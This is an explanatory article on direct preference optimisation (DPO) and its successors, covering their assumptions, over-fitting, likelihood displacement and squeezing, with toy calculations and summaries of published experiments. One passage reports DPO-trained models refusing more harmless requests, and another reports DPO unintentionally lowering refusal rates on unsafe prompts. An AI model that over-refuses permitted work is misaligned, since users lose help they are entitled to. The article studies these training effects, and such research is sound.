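DPO needs the reference policy's log-probabilities, but the reference is frozen and the responses are fixed, so one pass over the data before training can compute them. Offline reward-weighted SFT needs a similar single pass with a reward model, which must be trained first.

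### What the derivation assumes

DPO's derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Standard RLHF makes the same assumption, so it is no reason to prefer either method. If three responses beat one another in a cycle, each by two votes to one, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal rewards, and DPO would leave their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy (own calculation).

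DPO also needs comparisons that cover the responses of interest. Labels comparing only A and C determine the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of B. A policy with probabilities of 0.025, 0.900 and 0.075 for A, B and C has the same loss on those labels as π*, even though it nearly always answers B (own calculation). Comparing B with either A or C would determine its probability too. A real prompt has far more possible responses than anyone can compare, so the probabilities of the rest depend on how the model generalises. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs from the reference policy. When a public dataset came from another model, they first ran SFT on the dataset's preferred responses and used the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data.

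The last assumption is that the model family contains π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that exact RLHF and exact DPO then reach the same expected reward, provided that the reward model can also represent the true reward. If the family does not contain π*, their expected rewards can differ. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO then finds the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. An imbalance in these frequencies, which is harmless when the family contains π*, therefore changes the implicit reward that DPO finds.

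Their example uses three responses and a model with a single adjustable number θ. In the notation of the toy case, the rewards of A, B and C are again 0, 1 and 2, but the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model's probabilities are proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so anything that makes B more likely makes C less likely. If comparisons of A with B far outnumber the rest, DPO raises B because people prefer it to A, and C falls although it is the best response. At β = 1 the choice of loss and data leads to very different policies (own calculation):

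| Training | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF objective (reverse KL) | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Forward KL to π* | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against B | 0.09 | 0.85 |

In the last row, DPO lowers the average reward below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes. Exactly optimising the RLHF objective with the true reward can't do this. The reference policy is one of the candidates and its KL penalty is zero, so the best candidate's average reward must be at least as high, even after subtracting its own penalty.

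The example proves that DPO can fail in this way, but it is little evidence of how often DPO does, because a language model with billions of parameters is much less constrained than a model with one.

### Does DPO minimise a forward KL?

Ji and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF favour different policies whenever the model can't match π* exactly, because DPO minimises the forward KL and RLHF minimises the reverse KL. Their theorem proves a narrower claim.

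A generalised DPO loss uses K responses to each prompt, generated by the SFT model, which is also the reference policy. A reward model scores the responses, and the scores become shares proportional to exp(r/β_r). The policy's log-ratios become shares proportional to exp(β_π log [π_θ/π_ref]), where the product of β_r and β_π is the usual β. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares, which has the same gradient as the KL divergence with the reward shares as its first argument. For a group with one each of A, B and C at β_r = 1, the reward shares are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, while an untrained policy has shares of one third each (own calculation).

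As the number of responses per prompt, K, grows to infinity, the gradient of this loss approaches the gradient of the forward KL from the optimal policy to the trained policy. If β_π is not 1, a blend of the trained and reference policies replaces the trained policy in that KL. The theorem requires responses sampled from the reference policy, graded labels from a reward model and a very large K, whereas ordinary DPO uses two responses per prompt and a label that marks only the winner.

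If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, many single-winner labels average out to the reward's shares at β_r = 1, so recording only the winner makes little difference with enough labels. The number of responses compared does matter. In the one-parameter example, pairwise DPO ends with C at 0.48, while the forward-KL value is 0.57. The two constants can't explain this gap because they are equal when β = 1, and the pairs are equally common, as they would be if sampled from the uniform reference.

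Pairwise DPO minimises a KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities for each pair, with the true probabilities first. (Gopalan and colleagues call this order "reverse", another case of the confusing labels.) This can behave much like a forward KL over whole responses. In the earlier example, the model had to choose a capital city and a country independently. If the reference policy gives all four answers equal probability, pairwise DPO on equally common pairs gives each answer 0.25, as the forward KL did (own calculation). The argument is therefore a fair guide to how DPO tends to behave, but it does not hold exactly for the loss that most people use.

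### EXO and the early experiments

Ji and colleagues proposed efficient exact optimization (EXO) to follow the RLHF objective more closely. EXO computes the same two sets of shares and minimises the KL divergence with the policy's shares as the first argument. As K grows, its gradient aligns with that of the RLHF objective for any model family. The responses still come from the frozen SFT model, so EXO does not sample during training.

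EXO also has a version for preference pairs, but the guarantee for large K does not carry over to it. Giving the winner a share of exactly 1 would make the divergence infinite, so the winner gets 0.999 and the loser 0.001. This changes the target, so when labels favour C over A 88% of the time, pairwise EXO fits an implicit-reward difference of 5.26 instead of 2. At β_π = 1, C becomes 77 times as likely as A, compared with 2.96 times under π* (own calculation).

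The experiments on DPO and EXO date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of at most about 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

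Ji and colleagues found the opposite order on summaries and dialogue. They started from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and asked GPT-4 to compare each method's output with the response that people had preferred in the dataset:

| Method | Summaries: win rate | Dialogue: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, preference pairs | 30.5% | 37% |
| EXO, preference pairs | 55% | 51% |
| PPO | 52% | 52% |
| Generalised DPO, reward model | 41% | 49% |
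| EXO, reward model | 64% | 60% |

The comparison on pairs is hard to interpret because the two losses have different targets at the same β. The reward-model versions are a cleaner test because they have the same target policy and differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. EXO performed better on both tasks. In the sentiment task, increasing the number of responses per prompt from four to eight gave the generalised DPO loss a worse trade-off between reward and KL, while EXO's results began to settle. This fits the theory, since more responses bring the DPO loss closer to a true forward KL.

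The margins are less certain. Each GPT-4 win rate is based on 100 prompts, which alone gives a standard error of about five percentage points (own calculation). DPO and EXO used the same settings, and Ji and colleagues report tuning results for the two constants only for EXO. In a separate instruction-following test, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4, but by only 5 according to human judges. Ji and colleagues also disagree with Rafailov's team about DPO and PPO on summaries of the same kind of posts, which suggests that the base model and the implementation mattered a good deal.

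### Is ordinary SFT also learning a reward?

Implicit rewards have also served to connect DPO with plain SFT. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, argue that SFT is a special case of implicit-reward learning. They start from imitation: make the policy's distribution resemble the demonstrators', and add a KL penalty for leaving the base model. They rewrite this as a search over rewards, in which each candidate reward brings its own optimal policy. For one choice of how to measure resemblance, total variation, the search becomes

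maximise E_demonstrations[r(x, y)] − β log Z(x).

Substituting the formula for the reward cancels Z(x) once more. What remains is β E_demonstrations[log π_θ(y|x)] plus a constant, which is SFT.

The substitution is sound, but it follows an unsound step. That step replaces the measure of resemblance, f, with its convex conjugate, f*(t) = sup_u {ut − f(u)}. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), whose *f-GAN* is the source of this technique for many divergences, stress that t must stay where f* is defined. Wang and colleagues use f*(t) = t without limits. For total variation, where f(u) = ½|u − 1|, this is true only when t lies between −½ and ½. The implicit rewards of the toy π* at β = 1 span a range of 2, twice what the formula allows. If f*(t) = t held everywhere, the corresponding divergence would be zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others (own calculation). It would therefore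 require perfect imitation, and a KL penalty could have no influence. This also explains why the penalty disappears from SFT, which Wang and colleagues present as a key finding.

The broader claim that SFT and DPO both search among pairs of rewards and their optimal policies is true but weak, because any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for its own implicit reward. Even training on random text would keep a model in this space. SFT raises the implicit reward of demonstrations, while DPO fits the implicit reward to people's choices by widening the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one.

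The paper's practical advice can be judged separately from its theory. Because SFT lacks a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues suggest using a smaller learning rate for SFT before DPO. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The smaller rate raised the score after DPO from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B. The results with the usual rate came from another team's released models, so differences in training code may account for part of the gain. SimPO, a variant of DPO, did worse on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, when it followed SFT with the smaller rate on Mistral (14.9% against 22.6%). Replacing total variation with two other divergences, which keep a penalty in the loss, added between 0.2 and 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. Keeping the model closer to its starting point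 could explain all these gains without implicit rewards.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT and DPO learn different things. Combining the two losses gave poor results at every setting. When they alternated the methods over four rounds, DPO brought the win rate to 8%, 12% and 13% in the first three rounds, but each return to SFT cut it to about 5%, and the fourth round of DPO failed to raise it again. They conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting, though they expect better results where the demonstrations are closer to the best possible behaviour.

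## Why does DPO over-fit and lower the probability of good responses?

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends only on the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it becomes. Very different policies can also have the same margin, so training can lower the loss while making the preferred response less likely.

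### A loss with no stopping point

When 88% of people choose C over A, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2, the true difference in reward. But many datasets have only one label per pair. If that label favours C, the observed share is 100%, and the loss is −log σ(margin), which approaches zero but never reaches it (own calculation):

| Margin | Loss | π(C)/π(A), β = 10 | π(C)/π(A), β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
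| 0 | 0.693 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.49 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.66 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.09 | 8,811 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 2.96 | 194 million |

The correct margin is 2 for any β. With a higher β, the policy changes less for a given margin, but increasing the margin further still lowers the loss. A higher β therefore slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit it. The policy over-fits by treating one person's choice as a certainty. Extra labels help only gradually, because five people who each choose C with probability 88% will still all choose it 53% of the time (own calculation).

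Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO value a preference. They define a family of objectives that maximise

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the training responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

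Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 (own calculation). At 100% the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any finite KL penalty.

In principle RLHF has the same weakness, since a reward model that fitted such labels exactly would also need infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model protects RLHF because developers regularise it and it never fits the labels exactly. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

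The argument assumes a fully minimised loss, but real training runs stop well before that, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also limits over-fitting. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much control β has in practice. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, varied β on Llama 3.1 and found that it did not predictably limit how far DPO drifted from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the quality of the responses collapsed. The collapse alone doesn't support the theory, because a very weak penalty would also allow a large drift in ordinary RLHF. The lack of a predictable relationship between β and drift is better evidence.

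### IPO's bounded margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is to set Ψ(p) = p, so that a response's value is simply its chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), has the loss

(log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))².

The loss is zero when the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β), and it rises if the gap grows further. If every label favours C over A, the ratio π(C)/π(A) settles at 0.42 for β = 10, at 0.66 for β = 1 and at 59 for β = 0.1 (own calculation). A large β now keeps this ratio close to the reference policy's 0.4.

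IPO also has a different optimum from RLHF, even with unlimited labels. If 88% of those labels are for C, IPO at β = 1 gives a ratio of 0.59, whereas the optimal RLHF policy has a ratio of 2.96 (own calculation). The same β therefore has a different effect in the two methods.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on policies with three possible responses, each with its own adjustable logit. Each pair of responses had one label, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO always gave the top-ranked response, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. In another test, they report that DPO reduced the probability to zero for a response that never won. However, the dataset printed for that test has no comparisons involving that response, so neither loss could have changed its logit, and the printed version is probably a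 mistake. The claim does hold for a response that loses every comparison. These experiments illustrate the theory but are weak evidence about language models, where different responses depend on the same parameters.

Results with language models are mixed. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight families on safety preferences. The models trained with IPO rarely refused harmless requests and gave helpful answers, but they became only slightly safer. The models trained with DPO became much safer, but they refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. The comparison is imperfect because both methods used the default settings from their original papers, which may suit IPO less well than DPO.

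### Over-optimisation during the first epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in direct alignment methods, which train on preferences without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin between preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a fixed value. For each loss, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

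With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. The runs that drifted furthest from the reference model reached their highest win rate only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model was the most prone to this decline. IPO was less prone to it than the other two losses, and showed little or no decline with the largest model.

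The decline appears during the first pass through the data, when each pair is seen only once, so it can't come from repeated training on the same pairs. An unlimited margin isn't the only cause either, because SLiC's loss stops rewarding a larger margin at a fixed point, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO. IPO did better, possibly because, unlike SLiC, it pulls the policy back when the margin overshoots.

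A policy can also apply what it learns from one pair to many others. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward depended partly on response length, especially in weaker models. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Their curves fit a formula from earlier work on RLHF, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the match is weak evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

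It is also hard to tell when to stop training, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the data's limited coverage of possible responses. As in the earlier example with labels only for A and C, a policy that nearly always gives an unseen response can fit the data as well as a good policy can.

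### How the preferred response becomes less likely

A DPO step on "C preferred to A" can lower C's probability only if the responses share parameters. If each response had its own logit, the step would raise C's logit and lower A's by the same amount. C's log-probability would then rise in proportion to 1 − π(C) + π(A), which is never negative (own calculation).

A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with unembeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so C is partly similar to both A and B. Training on "C preferred to A" moves the hidden vector in the direction C − A = (−1, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the hidden vector lowers A's logit by 2, raises B's by 2 and leaves C's unchanged.

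If the unembeddings stay fixed and β = 1, one unit of movement produces the correct margin of 2. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.027, 0.892 and 0.081 (own calculation), even though B appears in no label. C's probability first rises from 0.200 to 0.205, then falls as B's grows. The optimal policy has the same margin but gives C a probability of 0.529.

IPO does not solve this problem. Its loss controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference (*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, 2023). In the example, IPO at β = 1 stops while C is still at 0.200, but at β = 0.1 it continues until C falls to 0.004 (own calculation).

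Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for any network. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After one small step on a pair, the preferred response becomes more likely only if

‖g_w‖² > g_w · g_l.

The right-hand side is large when the same change in parameters raises the probability of both responses, which tends to happen when they are similar. In Jian and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probability of the preferred response rose at first and then fell, as C's does above.

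They also claim that the preferred response's probability always rises more, or falls less, than the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. If the margin in the example grows from 2 to 3, the probability of C, the preferred response, falls by 0.049, while that of A, the rejected one, falls by only 0.023 (own calculation).

### Is the fall harmful?

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

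Some displacement is unavoidable if the reference policy comes from SFT on the preferred responses. If it matched the distribution of those responses exactly, any change to the policy would lower their average log-probability, because the reference policy would already fit them as well as possible. In the toy example, moving from the reference policy to the optimal policy lowers the average log-probability of reference responses by 0.33 (own calculation). Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped further.

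Razin and colleagues show that DPO can shift probability from a preferred response to one with the opposite meaning. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went mainly to harmless variants such as "yes".

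In their theory, this comes from the geometry in the example above. The tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes "No" a refusal, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden vectors along each response to get the totals H_w and H_l:

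CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The score has the same form as the condition from Jian and colleagues, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and a high score predicts displacement. To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

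They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt, the model generated two responses, and a judge model ranked refusals above answers. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

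The models became less safe on the same prompts they trained on, even as the loss fell, so over-fitting can't explain this result. The experiment is an unfavourable case because so many pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably benign in many ordinary uses.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but produced a smaller improvement. However, this filtering discards 95% of the data, and keeping much more than 15% brought the problem back.

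*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes ComPO, a method for using the difficult pairs instead of discarding them. ComPO makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. Both probabilities have to move in the right direction, whereas DPO only needs the gap between them to widen. Chen and colleagues select the difficult pairs by how close the two responses' likelihoods are. This differs from the CHES score, since two responses can be equally likely but have opposite meanings.

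### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer another explanation, which they call the squeezing effect. It doesn't require the two responses to be similar. Lowering the probability of one token must raise the probability of others, and most of the gain goes to the token that was already most likely.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and one large gradient step pushes down the last. The probabilities become 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 and 0.002 (own calculation). The two middle tokens lose more than half their probability although the loss has no term for them. A good response that uses one of them also becomes less likely, unless the direct push on that response is strong enough to compensate.

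The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is common in offline training, where people or other models wrote the responses. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred one. All of them became less likely during DPO. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the model's top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A policy that puts this much more probability on its top choices may start to repeat itself.

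Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones more likely. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, with a win rate of 47% against the usual procedure. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge and on when training stops.

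Likelihood displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability, and squeezing is one possible cause, though some later papers treat the two as the same thing. Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses explains the refusal experiment better than squeezing does, because the models had just generated the rejected responses themselves. When the responses come from other sources, both causes may contribute.

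Jian and colleagues also show that DPO can make a wrong answer more likely even when it makes the preferred answers more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on correct and incorrect responses to 11 × 12, but left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one. Among the responses in the dataset, DPO made the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted response also became more likely.

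### Do negative weights make training unbounded?

Squeezing comes from pushing probabilities down, which reward-weighted SFT never does directly. A common argument for non-negative weights is that negative weights also make training unbounded.

If the weights are fixed, a negative weight can make the loss unbounded below. For example, with a weight of 1 on response C and −1 on response A, the loss is −log π_θ(C) + log π_θ(A), which goes to minus infinity as A's probability goes to zero, and the push to lower log π_θ(A) never weakens. With non-negative weights, the loss has a finite minimum, where the policy's probabilities match the weighted frequencies of the responses.

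Unlike fixed weights, DPO's coefficient on both responses shrinks as the margin grows, and its loss can't fall below zero. Suppose A and C have separate logits and the learning rate is 0.1. Fixed weights widen the gap between the two log-probabilities by 200 after 1,000 steps and by 2,000 after 10,000, while DPO at β = 1 widens it by 5.3 and 7.6 (own calculation). This helps explain why removing the coefficient could make a model degenerate in the original DPO experiments.

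However, the log-probabilities can be unbounded even when the loss is bounded. If all the labels agree, the DPO loss approaches zero only as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities goes to infinity, though the gap grows slowly. The coefficient also depends only on the margin, so it doesn't change when both responses become less likely together. It may also shrink too little. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, finds that squeezing occurs with "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but the push on the rejected response is still too strong.

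The shape of the loss surface also matters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026) finds that negative updates quickly magnify errors in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes a training method that seeks flatter regions.

The argument against negative weights is therefore correct for a fixed-weight loss but too strong for DPO. A finite target for the gap is not enough to prevent displacement, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, which has such a target.

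### Unnormalised implicit rewards

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent explanation. The partition function cancels from DPO's loss, which made the method simple but left nothing in the loss to preserve the total probability of the two responses being compared. In the paper's example, three responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label prefers B to A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises the probability of C even though no one has judged it.

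Im and colleagues describe this as a failure to normalise the implicit reward. That description can be misleading, because the partition function of an implicit reward is always 1, although the share of it that belongs to the two responses in the dataset can change. The account identifies what the loss does not constrain, and it applies equally to methods with and without a reference model. But unlike the CHES score, it doesn't predict which pairs will cause displacement.

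Their remedy is to add a penalty when the pair's total probability changes:

λ (log [(π̄_θ(y_w|x) + π̄_θ(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x))])²,

where λ sets the strength and π̄ is the probability of a response raised to the power of one over its length, so that long responses don't count for less. In the earlier example with C preferred to A, the pair's total falls from 0.70 to 0.11, which gives a penalty of 3.5λ. Under the optimal policy the total is 0.71 and the penalty is almost zero.

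For other pairs, the penalty conflicts with the optimal policy. The total probability of the two best responses, B and C, should rise from 0.50 to 0.82, and that of the two worst, A and B, should fall from 0.80 to 0.47 (own calculation). Keeping the total constant therefore guards against uncontrolled changes, but the optimal policy does not always keep it constant.

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with and without the penalty. They call the penalised version of DPO N-DPO, and that of SimPO, which uses no reference model, N-SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average change in percentage points on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets:

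| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.2) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| SimPO | 26.3% (−3.3) | 26.7% (+1.1) | 5.2% (−0.7) |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% (−3.4) | 25.5% (+3.7) | 8.7% (−4.8) |

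N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with all three models. Llama's relative gain in win rate was 15% (own calculation), not the "> 20%" reported in the paper's abstract. N-DPO also adjusts DPO for length, but it did worse in a test without the penalty, so the length adjustment does not account for the whole gain. The penalty was less reliable for SimPO. It slightly lowered the win rate for two models, and for OLMo it raised the win rate but lowered the benchmark average by about four points (own calculation).

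The same experiments help explain why DPO can improve a model's answers while making good responses less likely. In Llama trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5. But the log-probability of the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely (own calculation). A few such tokens account for much of the fall in a response's probability, and the rest of the response may be almost as likely as before. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme changes.

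Cherednichenko and Klypa penalise changes in each response's likelihood separately, rather than changes in the pair's total. In their experiments on Gemma-2, DPO made the preferred responses much less likely, and their method largely prevented this decline. They also warn that a standard KL-style penalty can dominate training, because its gradient grows with the distance from the reference model while the preference loss's gradient is bounded. They therefore use a penalty whose gradient levels off.

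## What do the successors of DPO change?

DPO's successors still train the policy directly on fixed data, but each alters part of the loss. Some work without pairs or without a reference policy, some protect the preferred response, and some bring back the size of the reward. Their gradients are easiest to compare in a common form. A training step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction

a_w ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + a_l ∇log π_θ(y_l|x),

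where a positive weight pushes a response up and a negative weight pushes it down. If m is DPO's margin, its weights are βσ(−m) and −βσ(−m). Cherednichenko and Klypa point out that most direct alignment methods have a loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. In all such methods the two weights are equal and opposite.

The condition that Jian and colleagues give for DPO extends to unequal weights. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step makes the preferred response more likely only if a_w‖g_w‖² + a_l g_w·g_l is positive (own calculation). A loss can therefore keep the preferred response from becoming less likely by giving it a larger weight. In the earlier example, where training on "C preferred to A" mainly raised the probability of B, C drops below its starting probability of 0.200 once A has fallen to 0.3 and B has risen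 to 0.5. Stopping the fall at that point would require a weight on C six times the size of the weight on A (own calculation).

### Unpaired labels: KTO

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but users often give a simpler signal, such as a thumbs up or down on a single response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Write Δ for the log-ratio log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The loss is

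λ_D [1 − σ(β(Δ − z₀))] for a desirable response,

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − Δ))] for an undesirable one.

The constants λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point z₀ is KL(π_θ‖π_ref), so a desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the average for the policy's responses. Estimating z₀ properly would require sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. The name (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) and the shape of the loss come from prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

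The size of KTO's weight is λβσ(u)σ(−u), where u = β(Δ − z₀). It is largest at u = 0 and shrinks in both directions. At β = 1 and λ = 1, it is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.018 for a desirable response whose log-ratio is 4 below the reference point, whereas DPO's weight on a pair misordered by 4 would be 0.98 (own calculation). KTO thus nearly ignores examples that the policy gets badly wrong. This helps if the labels are mistaken, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that the policy needs.

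KTO also handles conflicting labels differently from DPO. Suppose 88% of the labels for C are "desirable" and 88% of those for A are "undesirable". If each response has its own logit, KTO keeps raising the probability of C relative to A without limit, though ever more slowly, whereas DPO stops when its implied preference for C reaches 88% (own calculation). Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it an advantage to follow the majority, and prove that DPO's optimal policy can favour the response that only a minority prefers. However, this happens only when the reference policy strongly favours that response, and exact RLHF has the same optimum. At β = 10, π* still gives A about twice the probability of C, which is the intended effect of the KL penalty.

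### No reference model: SimPO and ORPO

DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, but the trained model generates responses without the reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that in nearly half of the training pairs a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the model gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

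SimPO uses this average as the reward. Let n be the number of tokens in a response and p = exp(log π_θ(y|x)/n), the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss is

−log σ(β log p_w − β log p_l − γ),

where γ is a target margin that the preferred response should exceed. Dividing by length matters most. Without it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral-7B model, which wrote long, repetitive responses. Setting γ to zero gave 16.8%.

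Unlike DPO's optimum, SimPO's does not depend on the reference policy. If C and A are single tokens and 88% of people prefer C, SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 makes C 4.5 times as likely as A, whatever their probabilities were before training (own calculation). Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to do so. They measured only a modest KL divergence, but warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Compared with a standard DPO implementation, SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. Running the reference model separately would remove DPO's memory disadvantage.

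*ORPO* (2024) also drops the separate SFT stage. Its loss adds an odds-ratio term to SFT:

−log p_w − λ log σ(log [p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log [p_l/(1 − p_l)]).

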